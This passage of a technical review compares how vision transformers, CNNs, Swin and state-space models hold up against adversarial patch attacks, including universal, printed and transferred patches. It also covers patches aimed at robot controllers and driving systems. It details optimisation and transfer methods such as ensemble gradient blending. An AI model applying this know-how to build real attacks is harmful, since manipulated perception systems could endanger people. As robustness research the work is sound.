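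Croce and Hein's patch, placed freely and optimised well, left ResNet-50 with 1.2% accuracy, whereas Patch-Fool had left it with 24% on a different set of images. DeiT-small was still less accurate, but by about one point instead of 18. Croce and Hein also attacked the larger DeiT-Base with a patch fixed in the top-left corner. Their margin-loss attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, compared with 13.1% for Lovisotto and colleagues' attack in the same position. Much of the robustness that earlier tests found in both kinds of network was therefore due to weak optimisation or a fixed position. Among the adversarially trained models, however, DeiT-small kept about seven points more accuracy than ResNet-50.

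### One patch for any position

The attacks above make a new patch for every image and position. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) presents a search for a single pattern that works on any image at any offset. Shao argues that earlier patches had to line up exactly with the tokens, which made them impractical in the physical world. This is true when someone moves a finished patch, but the 47.9% fooling rate on DeiT-small shows that a patch made for an off-grid position can also work.

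Shao's method, G-Patch, trains a small network to produce the patch instead of adjusting the pixels directly. Five convolutional layers turn random numbers into a square patch, and a final step keeps the values within the valid range. A second component pastes the patch at a random position on a training image. The model under attack, whose weights stay fixed, then classifies the image, and training updates the generator's weights to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen class. After 40 passes over the data, Shao keeps the patch that performed best.

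The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the patch, at a random position, moved into the chosen class.

| Patch size | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48×48 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64×64 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| 80×80 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

Size explains much of this success. An 80-pixel patch contains at least 16 whole tokens at any offset, so it doesn't have to line up exactly with the grid to control complete tokens. But controlling whole tokens isn't enough, because the 48-pixel patch always contains at least four and almost never worked on the ViTs. The same pattern must also work on every image and produce one particular class.

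The 80-pixel patch covers about 13% of the image. Brown and colleagues' universal patches had to cover about 10% to fool CNNs in most conditions, so a transformer doesn't appear much easier to attack in this way, although the two experiments differ in many respects. Shao tested no CNN and did not try the obvious alternative to a generator, which is to optimise the pixels directly while varying the position at random, as Brown and colleagues had done. The results therefore show that a position-independent patch for transformers exists, but not that making one requires a generator. Swin, which had resisted single-token patches in Gu and colleagues' test, was the easiest of the three models to fool.

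### Printed patches, cameras and resizing

A camera usually records far more pixels than a classifier uses. If software shrinks a photograph from 2,240 pixels wide to 224, a ten-pixel shift in the photograph becomes a one-pixel shift in the model's input. No one can hold a camera steadily enough to keep a printed patch aligned with the token grid. Even if the patch appeared exactly 16 pixels wide, the width of a token, it would line up with the grid in only about one photograph in 256.

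Gu and colleagues' shift test moved the patch and left the scene in place, whereas moving the camera shifts both. If the image shifts sideways by one token, the patch keeps its alignment and surroundings, and only the position vectors differ. The patch might therefore remain more effective after such a shift than the 8.43% on DeiT-small suggests. A one-pixel shift would still misalign the pattern with the weights.

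Changes to the model, or to how it is run, could alter the effect of alignment. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer designed to give the same answer when the whole image shifts. It reports about 99% consistency under shifts of a fraction of a pixel, where pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Such a model would make steadier predictions on ordinary photographs, but an attack that worked in one frame should also keep working as the camera moved. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* instead runs an unchanged model at several grid offsets and averages the predictions. A finished patch would be aligned in only one of those runs, though an attacker who knew about the averaging could optimise for all of them.

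Cropping and resizing also affect digital attacks if the attacker supplies an image file instead of the model's final input. For example, if the software shrinks an image to 256×256 and keeps the central 224×224, it removes 16 pixels from each side, so a patch on the 16-pixel grid of the 256×256 image stays aligned. If it shrinks the image to 248×248 instead, it removes 12 pixels from each side, and a patch on that image's grid ends up misaligned. An attacker who knows the procedure can correct for the offset.

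Choosing a better starting point can't correct for changes in scale or angle. If a 64-pixel patch appears 5% larger, its pattern is about three pixels out of step at the right edge even when the left edge is aligned. A rotated square can't align with the token grid, but it can still contain whole tokens. At a tilt of 20 degrees, a patch 40 pixels wide always contains at least one whole token, whatever its offset. A 44-pixel patch does so at any angle. These patches cover 3.2% and 3.9% of a 224×224 image.

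Attackers therefore train patches over random transformations. Cools and colleagues varied the patches' position, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, scaled them to between 25% and 125% of their original size, and changed their brightness and contrast. They then tested the patches at random positions, but only digitally, and the patches were so large that each contained dozens of whole tokens at any offset. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) applies the same principle to robot controllers that take camera images and written instructions. It trains one patch to work at a new random position, skew and rotation in each frame.

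Another recent experiment, in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, can't separate alignment from the other effects of position. A 32×32 patch in the centre of the image moved ViT-B/16 to the chosen class in 96.7% of cases, against 2.7% at random positions. In a 224-pixel image, the centred patch starts at pixel 96, a multiple of 16, so it is aligned with the token grid, and a randomly placed one almost never is. But central patches also succeeded much more often than random ones against DenseNet-121, a CNN with no token grid (91.5% against 29.5%). With 64×64 patches, random placement beat the centre on ViT-B/16, by 87.9% to 79.9%. Two different transformers also have identical results for random 32×32 patches, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

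There is even less evidence from printed patches. Shao printed patches on A4 paper with a laser printer, stood them beside objects, and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The published examples include successful attacks on ViT-B/16 with a tilted camera and a bent sheet, but Shao gives no success rate. *IAP* (2025), a paper on patches that are hard to see, reports an average success rate of 70% for printed patches. That figure comes from five images each of five kinds of object, taken from varying viewpoints. This is too few images to separate the effect of the grid from the effects of distance, angle and lighting. As of October 2026, no published test appears to have measured where printed patches fell on the token grid, or to have compared a transformer with a similar CNN on the same photographs.

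## Token size, convolutional stems and windowed attention

Many networks combine parts of DeiT's design with parts of ResNet-50's, and comparing them should help show which part makes a network easier to fool. But few experiments change one part at a time, so most of the evidence comes from networks that differ in several ways.

### Token size and input resolution

A transformer with 16×16 tokens splits a 224×224 image into 196 tokens and a 384×384 image into 576. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked the 224×224 and 384×384 versions of two transformers with a 16×16 patch, which fills one token. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 images, and the last two rows are for the attack with momentum and the class-token term.

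| Attack | ViT-Base, 224 | ViT-Base, 384 | DeiT-Base, 224 | DeiT-Base, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| random search, corner | 49.8% | 65.9% | 57.3% | 71.2% |
| class-token attack, corner | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% |
| class-token attack, centre | 0.2% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 45.9% |

The larger input helped in every case. The gain was about 14 to 16 points against random search. Against the class-token attack, it was 27 to 34 points for DeiT-Base but only about two for ViT-Base.

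Extra tokens help because the patch competes with more tokens for attention. If all scores are equal, one token's weight falls from 1/197 to 1/577. A score lead that gives a token half of the attention among 197 tokens gives it only a quarter among 577. But the softmax is exponential, so the attacker can get back to half by raising the lead by about 1.1. The protection is therefore weak against an attack that can easily raise scores.

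Extra tokens can also make a model more vulnerable. A sticker 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image is 27 pixels wide in a 384-pixel image of the same scene, so its area is nearly that of three tokens. Joshi and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker three tokens on the 384×384 ViT, and that model did worst in their one-token test.

Lovisotto and colleagues found further evidence for this when they shrank the patch on the 224×224 models, keeping it in the corner and using the class-token attack.

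| Patch width | Share of one token | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| 14 | 77% | 1.9% | 24.2% |
| 12 | 56% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 22.3% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 25% | 50.1% | 65.3% |

For a similar share of the image, an adversarial patch does more damage at 384×384 than at 224×224. A 16-pixel patch covers 0.17% of a 384×384 image, which is between the shares that 8-pixel and 10-pixel patches cover at 224×224. It left ViT-Base with 1.9% accuracy, while the 8-pixel and 10-pixel patches left 50.1% and 22.3%. DeiT-Base kept 40.6% accuracy, compared with 65.3% and 52.8% under the smaller patches. At the higher resolution, the patch fills a whole token and gives the attacker 768 values to optimise instead of 192 or 300.

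This suggests that larger tokens would resist a small patch better, since a 16×16 patch fills only a quarter of a 32×32 token. But a 224×224 image has only 49 tokens of that size, so each would start with a larger share of the attention. The experiment used only models with 16×16 tokens, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Token size also affects how well a model tolerates random damage. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, blacked out random squares in 5,000 ImageNet images. With about half the image black, ViT-Base was 89.2% accurate when the squares were 16 pixels wide and 40.0% when they were 8 pixels wide. The smaller squares leave only about one in 16 of its 16×16 tokens intact. Swin-Base, whose first layers use 4×4 tokens, fell only from 93.3% to 88.4%.

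### Convolutional stems and hybrids

A plain ViT computes each token from its own square of the image, so no two tokens share a pixel. Some networks replace this step with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small overlapping filters. For example, four 3×3 layers with a stride of 2 also turn a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid. Each token then depends on a square 1 + 2(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 pixels wide, and the squares of neighbouring tokens overlap by 15 pixels.

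With such a stem, a 16×16 patch covers at most 256 of the 961 pixels that feed into any token, or 27%. The central pixels have more influence because they reach the token by more paths, but even a well-placed patch accounts for only about 44% of the paths. The rest of the image therefore contributes to every token. However, the patch now directly influences up to nine tokens.

It isn't obvious which effect should matter more. Croce and Hein's off-grid patches don't completely fill any token, but they fooled DeiT-small on every image, so partial control of several tokens can be enough. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that attention is especially vulnerable right after a convolutional network, because the network can produce very large activations. They proposed this explanation for an object detector, not a classifier.

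LeViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers before its attention layers, provides some evidence that convolution protects a transformer. Gu and colleagues trained it with the same recipe as their other models, and its fooling rate under a patch attack fell between those of the ViTs and the CNNs. But LeViT also shrinks its token grid between stages and averages its final tokens instead of using a class token, so the convolutional stem may not explain its difference from the ViTs.

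Fu and colleagues tested LeViT and Swin only against faint changes to the whole image. The table gives accuracy under projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, which change each pixel by at most 0.001 of its range. The last column is for a Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest total change that causes an error.

| Model | No attack | Gradient descent | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner |
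|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 35.0% | 25.4% | 10.8% |
| Swin-tiny | 81.0% | 38.8% | 35.8% | 28.8% |
| LeViT-384 | 82.6% | 42.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| DeiT-small | 79.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% | 43.8% |

Under gradient descent and AutoAttack, both mixed designs again fell between the plain transformer and the CNN, but this time the plain transformer was the most robust. Fu and colleagues conclude that convolution and local attention make transformers more vulnerable to these attacks. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, LeViT-384 kept more accuracy than DeiT-small. Robustness to these attacks does not predict robustness to patches, because DeiT-small's lead over ResNet-50 reverses when the attacker controls a whole token.

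### Swin's shifted windows

Swin restricts each token's attention to a window of 7×7 tokens. The next layer shifts the windows by three tokens, so tokens that were in separate windows can exchange information. Between stages, the network merges each 2×2 block of tokens into one, so a 7×7 window covers more of the image.

The table tracks an aligned 16×16 patch that lies inside one window. The last column shows how much higher each patched token must score than the others for the patch to receive half of the window's attention, assuming the other tokens all have the same score. The value for a plain ViT is 5.3.

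| Stage | Token width | Share of image in one window | Tokens the patch fills, of 49 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pixels | 1.6% | 16 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8 pixels | 6.3% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 16 pixels | 25% | 1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 32 pixels | 100% | a quarter of one | – |

A patch should therefore capture attention more easily within a window than in a ViT. But it reaches few tokens at first, and only the last two of Swin-tiny's 12 layers have a window that covers the whole image. By then the patch covers only part of one token, though its influence has already spread to neighbouring tokens.

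Gu and colleagues found Swin about as robust as the CNNs in their test. They conjecture that a single patch can't manipulate Swin's attention because the attention is local and the shifted windows group the patch with different tokens in different layers. The arithmetic above supports the claim that a patch has limited reach, but not the claim that attention inside a window is hard to manipulate.

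Du and colleagues included Swin but no CNN in their Patch-Fool test. Fu and colleagues had attacked ResNets with nearly the same settings, also at random tokens. The two groups' one-token results for the three DeiTs differ by at most a point, so a rough comparison across the studies is reasonable. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Model | Tested by | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
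| DeiT-small | Du and colleagues | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-Base | Du and colleagues | 25.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Fu and colleagues | 31.6% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Fu and colleagues | 32.1% | 10.4% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Swin-tiny | Du and colleagues | 40.3% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Swin-small | Du and colleagues | 52.6% | 22.9% | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| Swin-Base | Du and colleagues | 43.7% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 2.2% |

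All three Swin models did better than either ResNet at every budget. Swin-Base was also the strongest of the models selected from Joshi and colleagues' 2023 test, in which the attacker chose the token. Differences in training could explain part of Swin's lead over the ResNets, which were older official models, but three groups have found Swin much harder to fool with one token than a small plain transformer.

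### Would an attack designed for windows change the result?

None of these attacks exploits Swin's layout. Gu and colleagues used plain cross-entropy, and Patch-Fool's attention term was designed for global attention. An attack built for Swin could place the patch where several windows meet, so that it disturbs more of them directly. It could also raise the patched tokens' attention scores for queries in the same window, and concentrate on the last stage, where attention is global. Lovisotto and colleagues expect attention mechanisms other than the usual dot product to share less of the weakness they identified. Swin uses the dot product within each window, so it may still have that weakness. Their class-token loss wouldn't work on Swin, which has no class token.

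As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a patch attack designed for shifted windows. Swin's robustness is therefore less certain than that of a plain ViT or DeiT, which researchers have attacked with methods designed for them. DeiT-Base also seemed fairly robust until attacks improved.

The universal patches that Shao trained for random positions fooled Swin-Base more often than ViT-Base at every size he tested. Limiting the patch's range of pixel values also weakened it less against Swin than against ViT. Shao attributes Swin's greater vulnerability to its reliance on low-level features such as local texture.

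Swin's layout suggests two other explanations. First, a randomly placed patch lines up with Swin's 4-pixel grid at one offset in 16 and with ViT's 16-pixel grid at one in 256, so a fixed pattern should tolerate random placement better on Swin. Second, a patch at least 55 pixels wide contains a whole first-stage window at any offset, and attention within that window includes no tokens from the scene. Shao tested neither explanation. Shao's patches covered at least 4.6% of the image and had to produce a chosen class on any photograph, whereas Gu's and Du's groups optimised token-sized patches for single images. Both findings can be right, and Swin's advantage may hold only for small patches.

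### Class tokens, averaging and registers

ViT and DeiT predict from the class token, which combines information from the image tokens according to its attention weights. If the patch receives half of the class token's attention in the last layer, it supplies half of the weighted average that the token receives there. A network that averages its final tokens gives each one equal weight, as ResNet-50 does with the positions of its last feature map. With global attention, equal weighting may help little, since every token can attend to the patch in earlier layers.

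The class token is a useful target for attacks on models that have one. With the patch in the centre, Lovisotto and colleagues reduced DeiT-Base's accuracy to 11.7% by directing the class token's attention to the patch. Accuracy was 28.5% when they directed the average query's attention instead, and 20.9% when they used cross-entropy alone. These results don't show that removing the class token would make a model more robust.

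Some of the difference that Gu and colleagues attribute to attention could instead come from how each network reads out its prediction. ResNet, Swin and MLP-Mixer all did better than DeiT in their test, and unlike DeiT, they average their final features. Averaging can't be sufficient protection, because BEiT, a transformer that also averages its tokens, did slightly worse than a ViT with a class token in Joshi and colleagues' 2023 one-token test, although the two had different pre-training. Training one transformer with each read-out and attacking both versions would be a cleaner experiment, but neither Gu's nor Lovisotto's group did this.

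Register tokens are extra tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no part of the image. Developers began adding them in 2023 to collect the attention that large transformers otherwise direct to background tokens. They might protect against a patch by drawing attention away from it. If one register has the same attention score as the patch, a patch that would have received half of the attention receives a third. The attacker can get back to half by raising the patch's score by 0.7, so the protection is probably small.

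The patch comparisons from 2021 and 2022 include no model with registers. DINOv3 has them, and in Cools and colleagues' test it missed more people than one older ViT without registers and about as many as another. The models' pre-training also differed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of registers.

### ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers, cuts the image into 4×4-pixel squares with non-overlapping filters, then applies 7×7 filters, and finally averages its features. In the standard sizes, the first two stages each have three layers of 7×7 filters, so the theoretical receptive field is 224 pixels wide at the end of the second stage, compared with 99 for ResNet-50. A patch can therefore influence distant features in much earlier layers of ConvNeXt, although the effective receptive field is probably much smaller than the theoretical one.

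This faster spread doesn't seem to have made ConvNeXt weak. ConvNeXt V2 Base beat all three ResNets in the 2023 one-token test by Joshi and colleagues. However, it was also trained with newer methods than the ResNets, including pre-training on partly hidden images, so its advantage may not come from its layers.

ConvNeXt's results also weaken an earlier argument for transformers. Malik and colleagues covered about half of each image with 16-pixel black squares, using images that nearly all the models had classified correctly when intact. ResNet-50 classified only 2.4% of the covered images correctly, while the smallest ConvNeXt classified 70.1% correctly, close to the 72.5% of a tiny ViT. A CNN can therefore tolerate missing parts of an image, and ResNet-50's failure on this kind of test is weak evidence about CNNs in general. The squares were not adversarial, so the test measured only tolerance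 of missing information.

### State-space models

A state-space model reads the tokens one after another and carries information forward in a hidden state, h. At step t it computes

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, yₜ = Chₜ, with Ā = exp(ΔA)

where xₜ is the current token and yₜ the output. Ā sets how much of the old state survives, B̄ how the new token enters, and C how the model reads the state. Mamba, the best-known version, computes B, C and the step size Δ from the token itself. VMamba applies this to images by scanning the tokens in four directions, so that information can travel from any token to any other.

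An attacker who controls a token therefore also controls how much of the old state the model keeps. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5%. A patch that raised Δ could erase much of what the model had read so far in that scan and write its own content instead. But the model has no softmax through which one token can take attention from all the others, and in the first layer each later token sets its own C, which the attacker doesn't control.

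Du and colleagues used gradients to examine which parameters matter in white-box attacks. They found that B and C contribute most to VMamba's vulnerability, and that Δ has a protective effect that grows with model size. This doesn't support the idea that attackers mainly exploit Δ, though an attack designed to target Δ might behave differently.

VMamba was more robust than Swin to Patch-Fool attacks on randomly chosen tokens. The table gives accuracy on the same 2,500 images used for Swin.

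| Model | No attack | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-tiny | 83.1% | 50.7% | 24.8% | 17.7% | 11.5% |
| VMamba-small | 84.7% | 59.9% | 35.3% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| VMamba-Base | 83.7% | 59.7% | 30.8% | 16.2% | 10.2% |

With one token attacked, VMamba was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than the Swin model of the same size. Du and colleagues observe that VMamba's accuracy usually fell by more points than Swin's when the attack grew from one token to four, and infer that VMamba is more sensitive to the number of attacked tokens. However, VMamba's accuracy started higher, and VMamba-tiny kept 23% of its one-token accuracy with four tokens attacked, compared with 5% for Swin-tiny.

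Placing patches at random positions probably makes VMamba look more robust than it is. Du and colleagues also attacked chosen positions and found that VMamba, much like a ResNet, was more vulnerable the closer the patch was to the centre. The attack may also have been weaker against VMamba, because VMamba has no attention weights for Patch-Fool's extra term to act on, and the study included no replacement term that targets the scan.

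Results for whole-image attacks favour transformers more than results for patch attacks do. Malik and colleagues found that small state-space models resisted faint white-box perturbations better than Swin, but larger ones did not.

VMamba also shares Swin's staged layout, with small tokens that merge as the network gets deeper. Its large lead over DeiT could therefore come from the layout, so the comparison with Swin is a fairer test of scanning against attention. Vision Mamba (Vim) uses scanning layers in a layout like ViT's, so it is a closer counterpart to DeiT, but these patch results do not include it.

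## Whether a patch made for one family fools the other

In almost every comparison so far, the attacker had the weights of the network under attack. Someone who sticks a printed patch on a road sign usually doesn't know which network will process the image, and may have to make the patch using a substitute model. Unless patches transfer easily between CNNs and transformers, the attacker must guess which kind the target is and choose a substitute of the same kind.

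### A patch that transfers and a method that works again

Let S be the substitute and T the target. An attacker can look for two different patches:

p_S = the content that maximises L(f_S(x′), y)

p_T = the content that maximises L(f_T(x′), y)

A patch made on one model transfers if it fools another. An attack method developed on CNNs carries over to transformers if rerunning it on a transformer produces a patch that fools that transformer. Only transfer helps an attacker who has no access to the target model.

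There is plenty of evidence that methods for attacking CNNs also work on ViTs. Gu and colleagues, for example, attacked DeiT-small with a method from Karmon and colleagues' work on a CNN. Kumar and Agarwal used ready-made patches, so their test did measure whether the patches themselves transfer. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse. Cools and colleagues describe their work as a study of transfer from CNN detectors to ViT classifiers, but they appear to have optimised patches for each ViT, in which case the method transferred rather than the patches.

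### Patches made for one image

Gu and colleagues tested whether token-sized patches transfer between their four matched networks. The table gives the fooling rates. The last row is from their shift test, where they moved each network's own patch by one pixel.

| Patch made for | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DeiT-small | Tested on ResNet-18 | Tested on DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 0.3% | 0.16% | 2.2% |
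| DeiT-small | 0.04% | – | 0.09% | 1.79% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.09% | 0.22% | – | 1.9% |
| DeiT-tiny | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.06% | – |
| the same network, then shifted | 0.06% | 0.27% | 0.22% | 2.54% |

The paper doesn't state whether its rows or its columns are the networks that the patches came from. The columns seem to be the targets, because the rates in each column are close to the rate for that network's own patch after a one-pixel shift. If so, a patch from another network did about as much harm as the target's own patch did when misaligned by one pixel.

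Transfer also failed within each family, even though all four networks had the same training data and recipe. A patch made for DeiT-small fooled DeiT-tiny on 1.79% of images, no more than one made for a ResNet did, and a patch made for ResNet-50 almost never fooled ResNet-18. Because patches of this size rarely transferred even within a family, the test can't show whether transfer between families is harder.

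Larger patches did more harm to the other family. A 112-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image, fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.75% of images when made for ResNet-50, and fooled ResNet-50 on 5.5% when made for DeiT-small. But each network's own 112-pixel patch, shifted by four pixels, did about as much harm as these transferred patches, so much of the damage may come from covering the image with noise rather than from better transfer.

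The patches didn't transfer well to other images either. A 112-pixel patch made for one image fooled the same network on other images 8.1% of the time for ResNet-50 and 13.4% for DeiT-small. Fu and colleagues tested transfer only between positions within one image, so their results don't show whether patches transfer between models.

### Faint changes to the whole image

The best-known measurements of transfer between the families use attacks on the whole image rather than patches. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) let the attacker change every pixel by up to 6.2% of its range, about 16 grey levels. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 ImageNet images that both classified correctly, ran three attacks on the first network, and recorded how often the altered images also fooled the second. The table gives the highest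 of the three rates. BiT is a ResNet with larger-scale pre-training, group normalisation and weight standardisation.

| Made on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples don't readily transfer between CNNs and transformers. The broad pattern supports this, since examples made on one network fooled others of the same type almost 90% of the time. But examples made on BiT-50 fooled ResNet-50, another CNN, about as rarely as examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16, a transformer. Differences in training and normalisation seem able to reduce transfer as much as the difference between convolution and attention.

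Transfer was also uneven, with changes made on ViT-B/16 fooling ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images and changes made on ResNet-50 fooling ViT-B/16 on 23.8%. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, found the same asymmetry at lower rates. With projected gradient descent, changes made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another CNN, on 49.0% of images but ViT-B/16 on only 2.3%. Changes made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 10.2%. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step of the attack, which keeps the pattern from fitting the model it is made on too closely, raised the rate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 from 2.3% to 7.1%, and the rate from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 from 10.2% to 36.7%.

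The asymmetry probably arises because ResNets are easier to fool with faint changes to the whole image, whichever model the changes were made for. If so, patches could show the opposite asymmetry, because a DeiT is easier to fool than a ResNet when the attacker controls a whole token. The rates in Gu's transfer test are too close to zero to show whether they do.

An attacker who uses a transformer as the substitute model can also improve transfer. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that conventional attacks built on ViTs transferred only moderately to CNNs, and proposed reading a prediction from the class token after every layer instead of only the last. One ViT then acts as an ensemble of shallower and deeper networks, and image changes that fool all of them transferred better to CNNs and to other transformers.

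### Universal patches on street scenes

In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues tested whether real patches made for CNNs fool a transformer, and the reverse. They used seven models that label every pixel of a street photograph as road, pedestrian, sky and so on. Six were CNNs (three sizes of PIDNet, two versions of BiSeNet, and ICNet) and one, SegFormer, was a transformer.

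They made one universal patch per model, using 2,975 training images from Cityscapes. Each patch was 200×200 pixels, about 2% of a 1024×2048 image, and sat in the centre. At each step they rescaled, cropped and sometimes flipped the photograph, pasted the patch on unchanged, and updated the patch to raise the loss on the pixels the model still labelled correctly. They then tested each patch on all seven models, using validation images. They measured mean IoU, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the area of the two regions combined, averaged over the classes.

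| Model | Random noise patch | Patch made for this model | Most harmful patch made for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

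Patches made for another model lowered the score by at most 0.23 points more than random noise did. The CNN patches barely affected SegFormer, and SegFormer's patch barely affected the CNNs. But a patch made for one size of PIDNet didn't work on the other two sizes either. As with Gu's token-sized patches, this is strong evidence that patches are specific to a model, but it doesn't show a particular barrier between convolution and attention.

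Shekhar and colleagues also report that patches on CNNs mostly disturbed the labels near the patch, while the patch on SegFormer changed labels far away. In one image, SegFormer labelled sky and trees at the left and top edges as buildings. This would be expected if attention spreads a patch's influence faster than convolution does. However, the evidence is four example images, and the CNNs shown (PIDNet-L, ICNet and BiSeNetV1) lost between 4 and 11 points to their own patches. The examples don't include BiSeNetV2, which lost 39 points, more than SegFormer's 36. A patch covering 2% of the image probably couldn't do that much damage to a CNN without changing labels well beyond its edges.

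### Raising the odds

Training a patch on many images and positions can improve transfer. The pattern can't depend on the details of one photograph, so it may rely more on features that several networks share. This isn't enough by itself, since the street-scene patches were universal and still failed on other models.

A second way is to make the patch on several substitutes at once:

maximise Σ L(f_m(x′), y) over p, summing over the substitutes m

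*ImageNet-Patch* optimized each patch against an ensemble of models by applying random rotations and shifts to the patch, summing the gradients from every model, and updating the patch with the sum. The models were all CNNs, which probably explains why, in the test by Kumar and Agarwal, the patches did far more harm to ResNet-50, which was not in the ensemble, than to the transformers.

Mahmood and colleagues showed what happens when the ensemble covers both families. They started from a possible defence, a system that picks a ViT-L/16 or a large BiT at random to classify each image. Changes made on the ViT alone fooled the ViT every time and the BiT on 26.3% of images, so they would succeed about 63% of the time. The group then designed an attack, SAGA, that blends the gradients of both networks and moves the image along the sign of

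G = Σ αₖ ∂Lₖ/∂x + Σ αᵥ φᵥ ⊙ ∂Lᵥ/∂x

The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the transformers. The attacker chooses the α weights, and φᵥ is the transformer's attention rollout multiplied by the image, which concentrates the changes where the transformer attends. SAGA succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images. Low transfer therefore protects a mixed system only while the attacker has neither the model weights of one of its members nor a good substitute for that member. SAGA makes faint changes across the whole image, so its success rate may not hold for a patch, but an attacker could combine the gradients in the same way to make one.

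When the attacker could only send queries, the mixed system kept 32.1 points more accuracy on ImageNet than a single network. Some of that gain may come from choosing the network at random, which makes answers to repeated queries inconsistent.

Making the substitute harder to fool can also help a patch transfer. *When Robots Obey the Patch* cites earlier findings that adversarial examples transfer better from substitutes with some adversarial training, because such networks rely more on features that different architectures share. Training a large robot controller this way would take a lot of compute, so the method imitates the effect. An inner step adds a faint change to each image that counteracts the attack by lowering its loss, and an outer step improves the patch until it succeeds despite that change.

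### Models that share an encoder

Many current systems start from a vision component that someone else trained. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, usually processes images with a ready-made encoder such as CLIP's, and a robot controller is often a fine-tuned vision-language model. An attacker who doesn't know the final system may still have the public model its developers started from.

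Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested this on three robot controllers. They optimised a universal patch covering 5% of the camera image on the public vision-language model behind each controller. Part of their loss lowers the similarity between each image token's vectors with and without the patch, including tokens the patch doesn't cover. The patch can affect those tokens only through self-attention, so the loss rewards patches that spread their influence this way, which may be what makes transformers vulnerable.

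Pang and colleagues report substantial drops in the rate at which the robots completed their tasks. A patch of random noise alone cut the average success of two controllers, OpenVLA from 68.75% to 48.98% and UniVLA from 93.08% to 67.55%, so only damage beyond that is evidence of transfer. The effect was strongest when the substitute was the model the controller was actually built from. It nearly vanished when fine-tuning had changed the shared representation a lot, or when the controller refined its movements over several steps, which smoothed out the disturbance.

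Transfer looked much stronger in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), which tested three driving systems in a simulator. The researchers placed patches on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard, and optimised them by querying the models, without gradients. Transfer rates ranged from 73% to 91%. These rates are ratios of a patch's success on another model to same-model success, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of attacks succeeded. They can also look high if the models sometimes recommend the unsafe action with no patch in view, because those errors count as successes for every patch.

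Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to shared CLIP encoders, but their evidence is limited. They say that OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it from transferred patches, yet its average vulnerability to patches from other models was 0.810, against 0.82 for Dolphins, the most vulnerable. They also group LeapVAD with the CLIP-based models, although their list of components gives Qwen-VL as its encoder. The three systems also differ in their language models and in how they combine text with images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the encoder.

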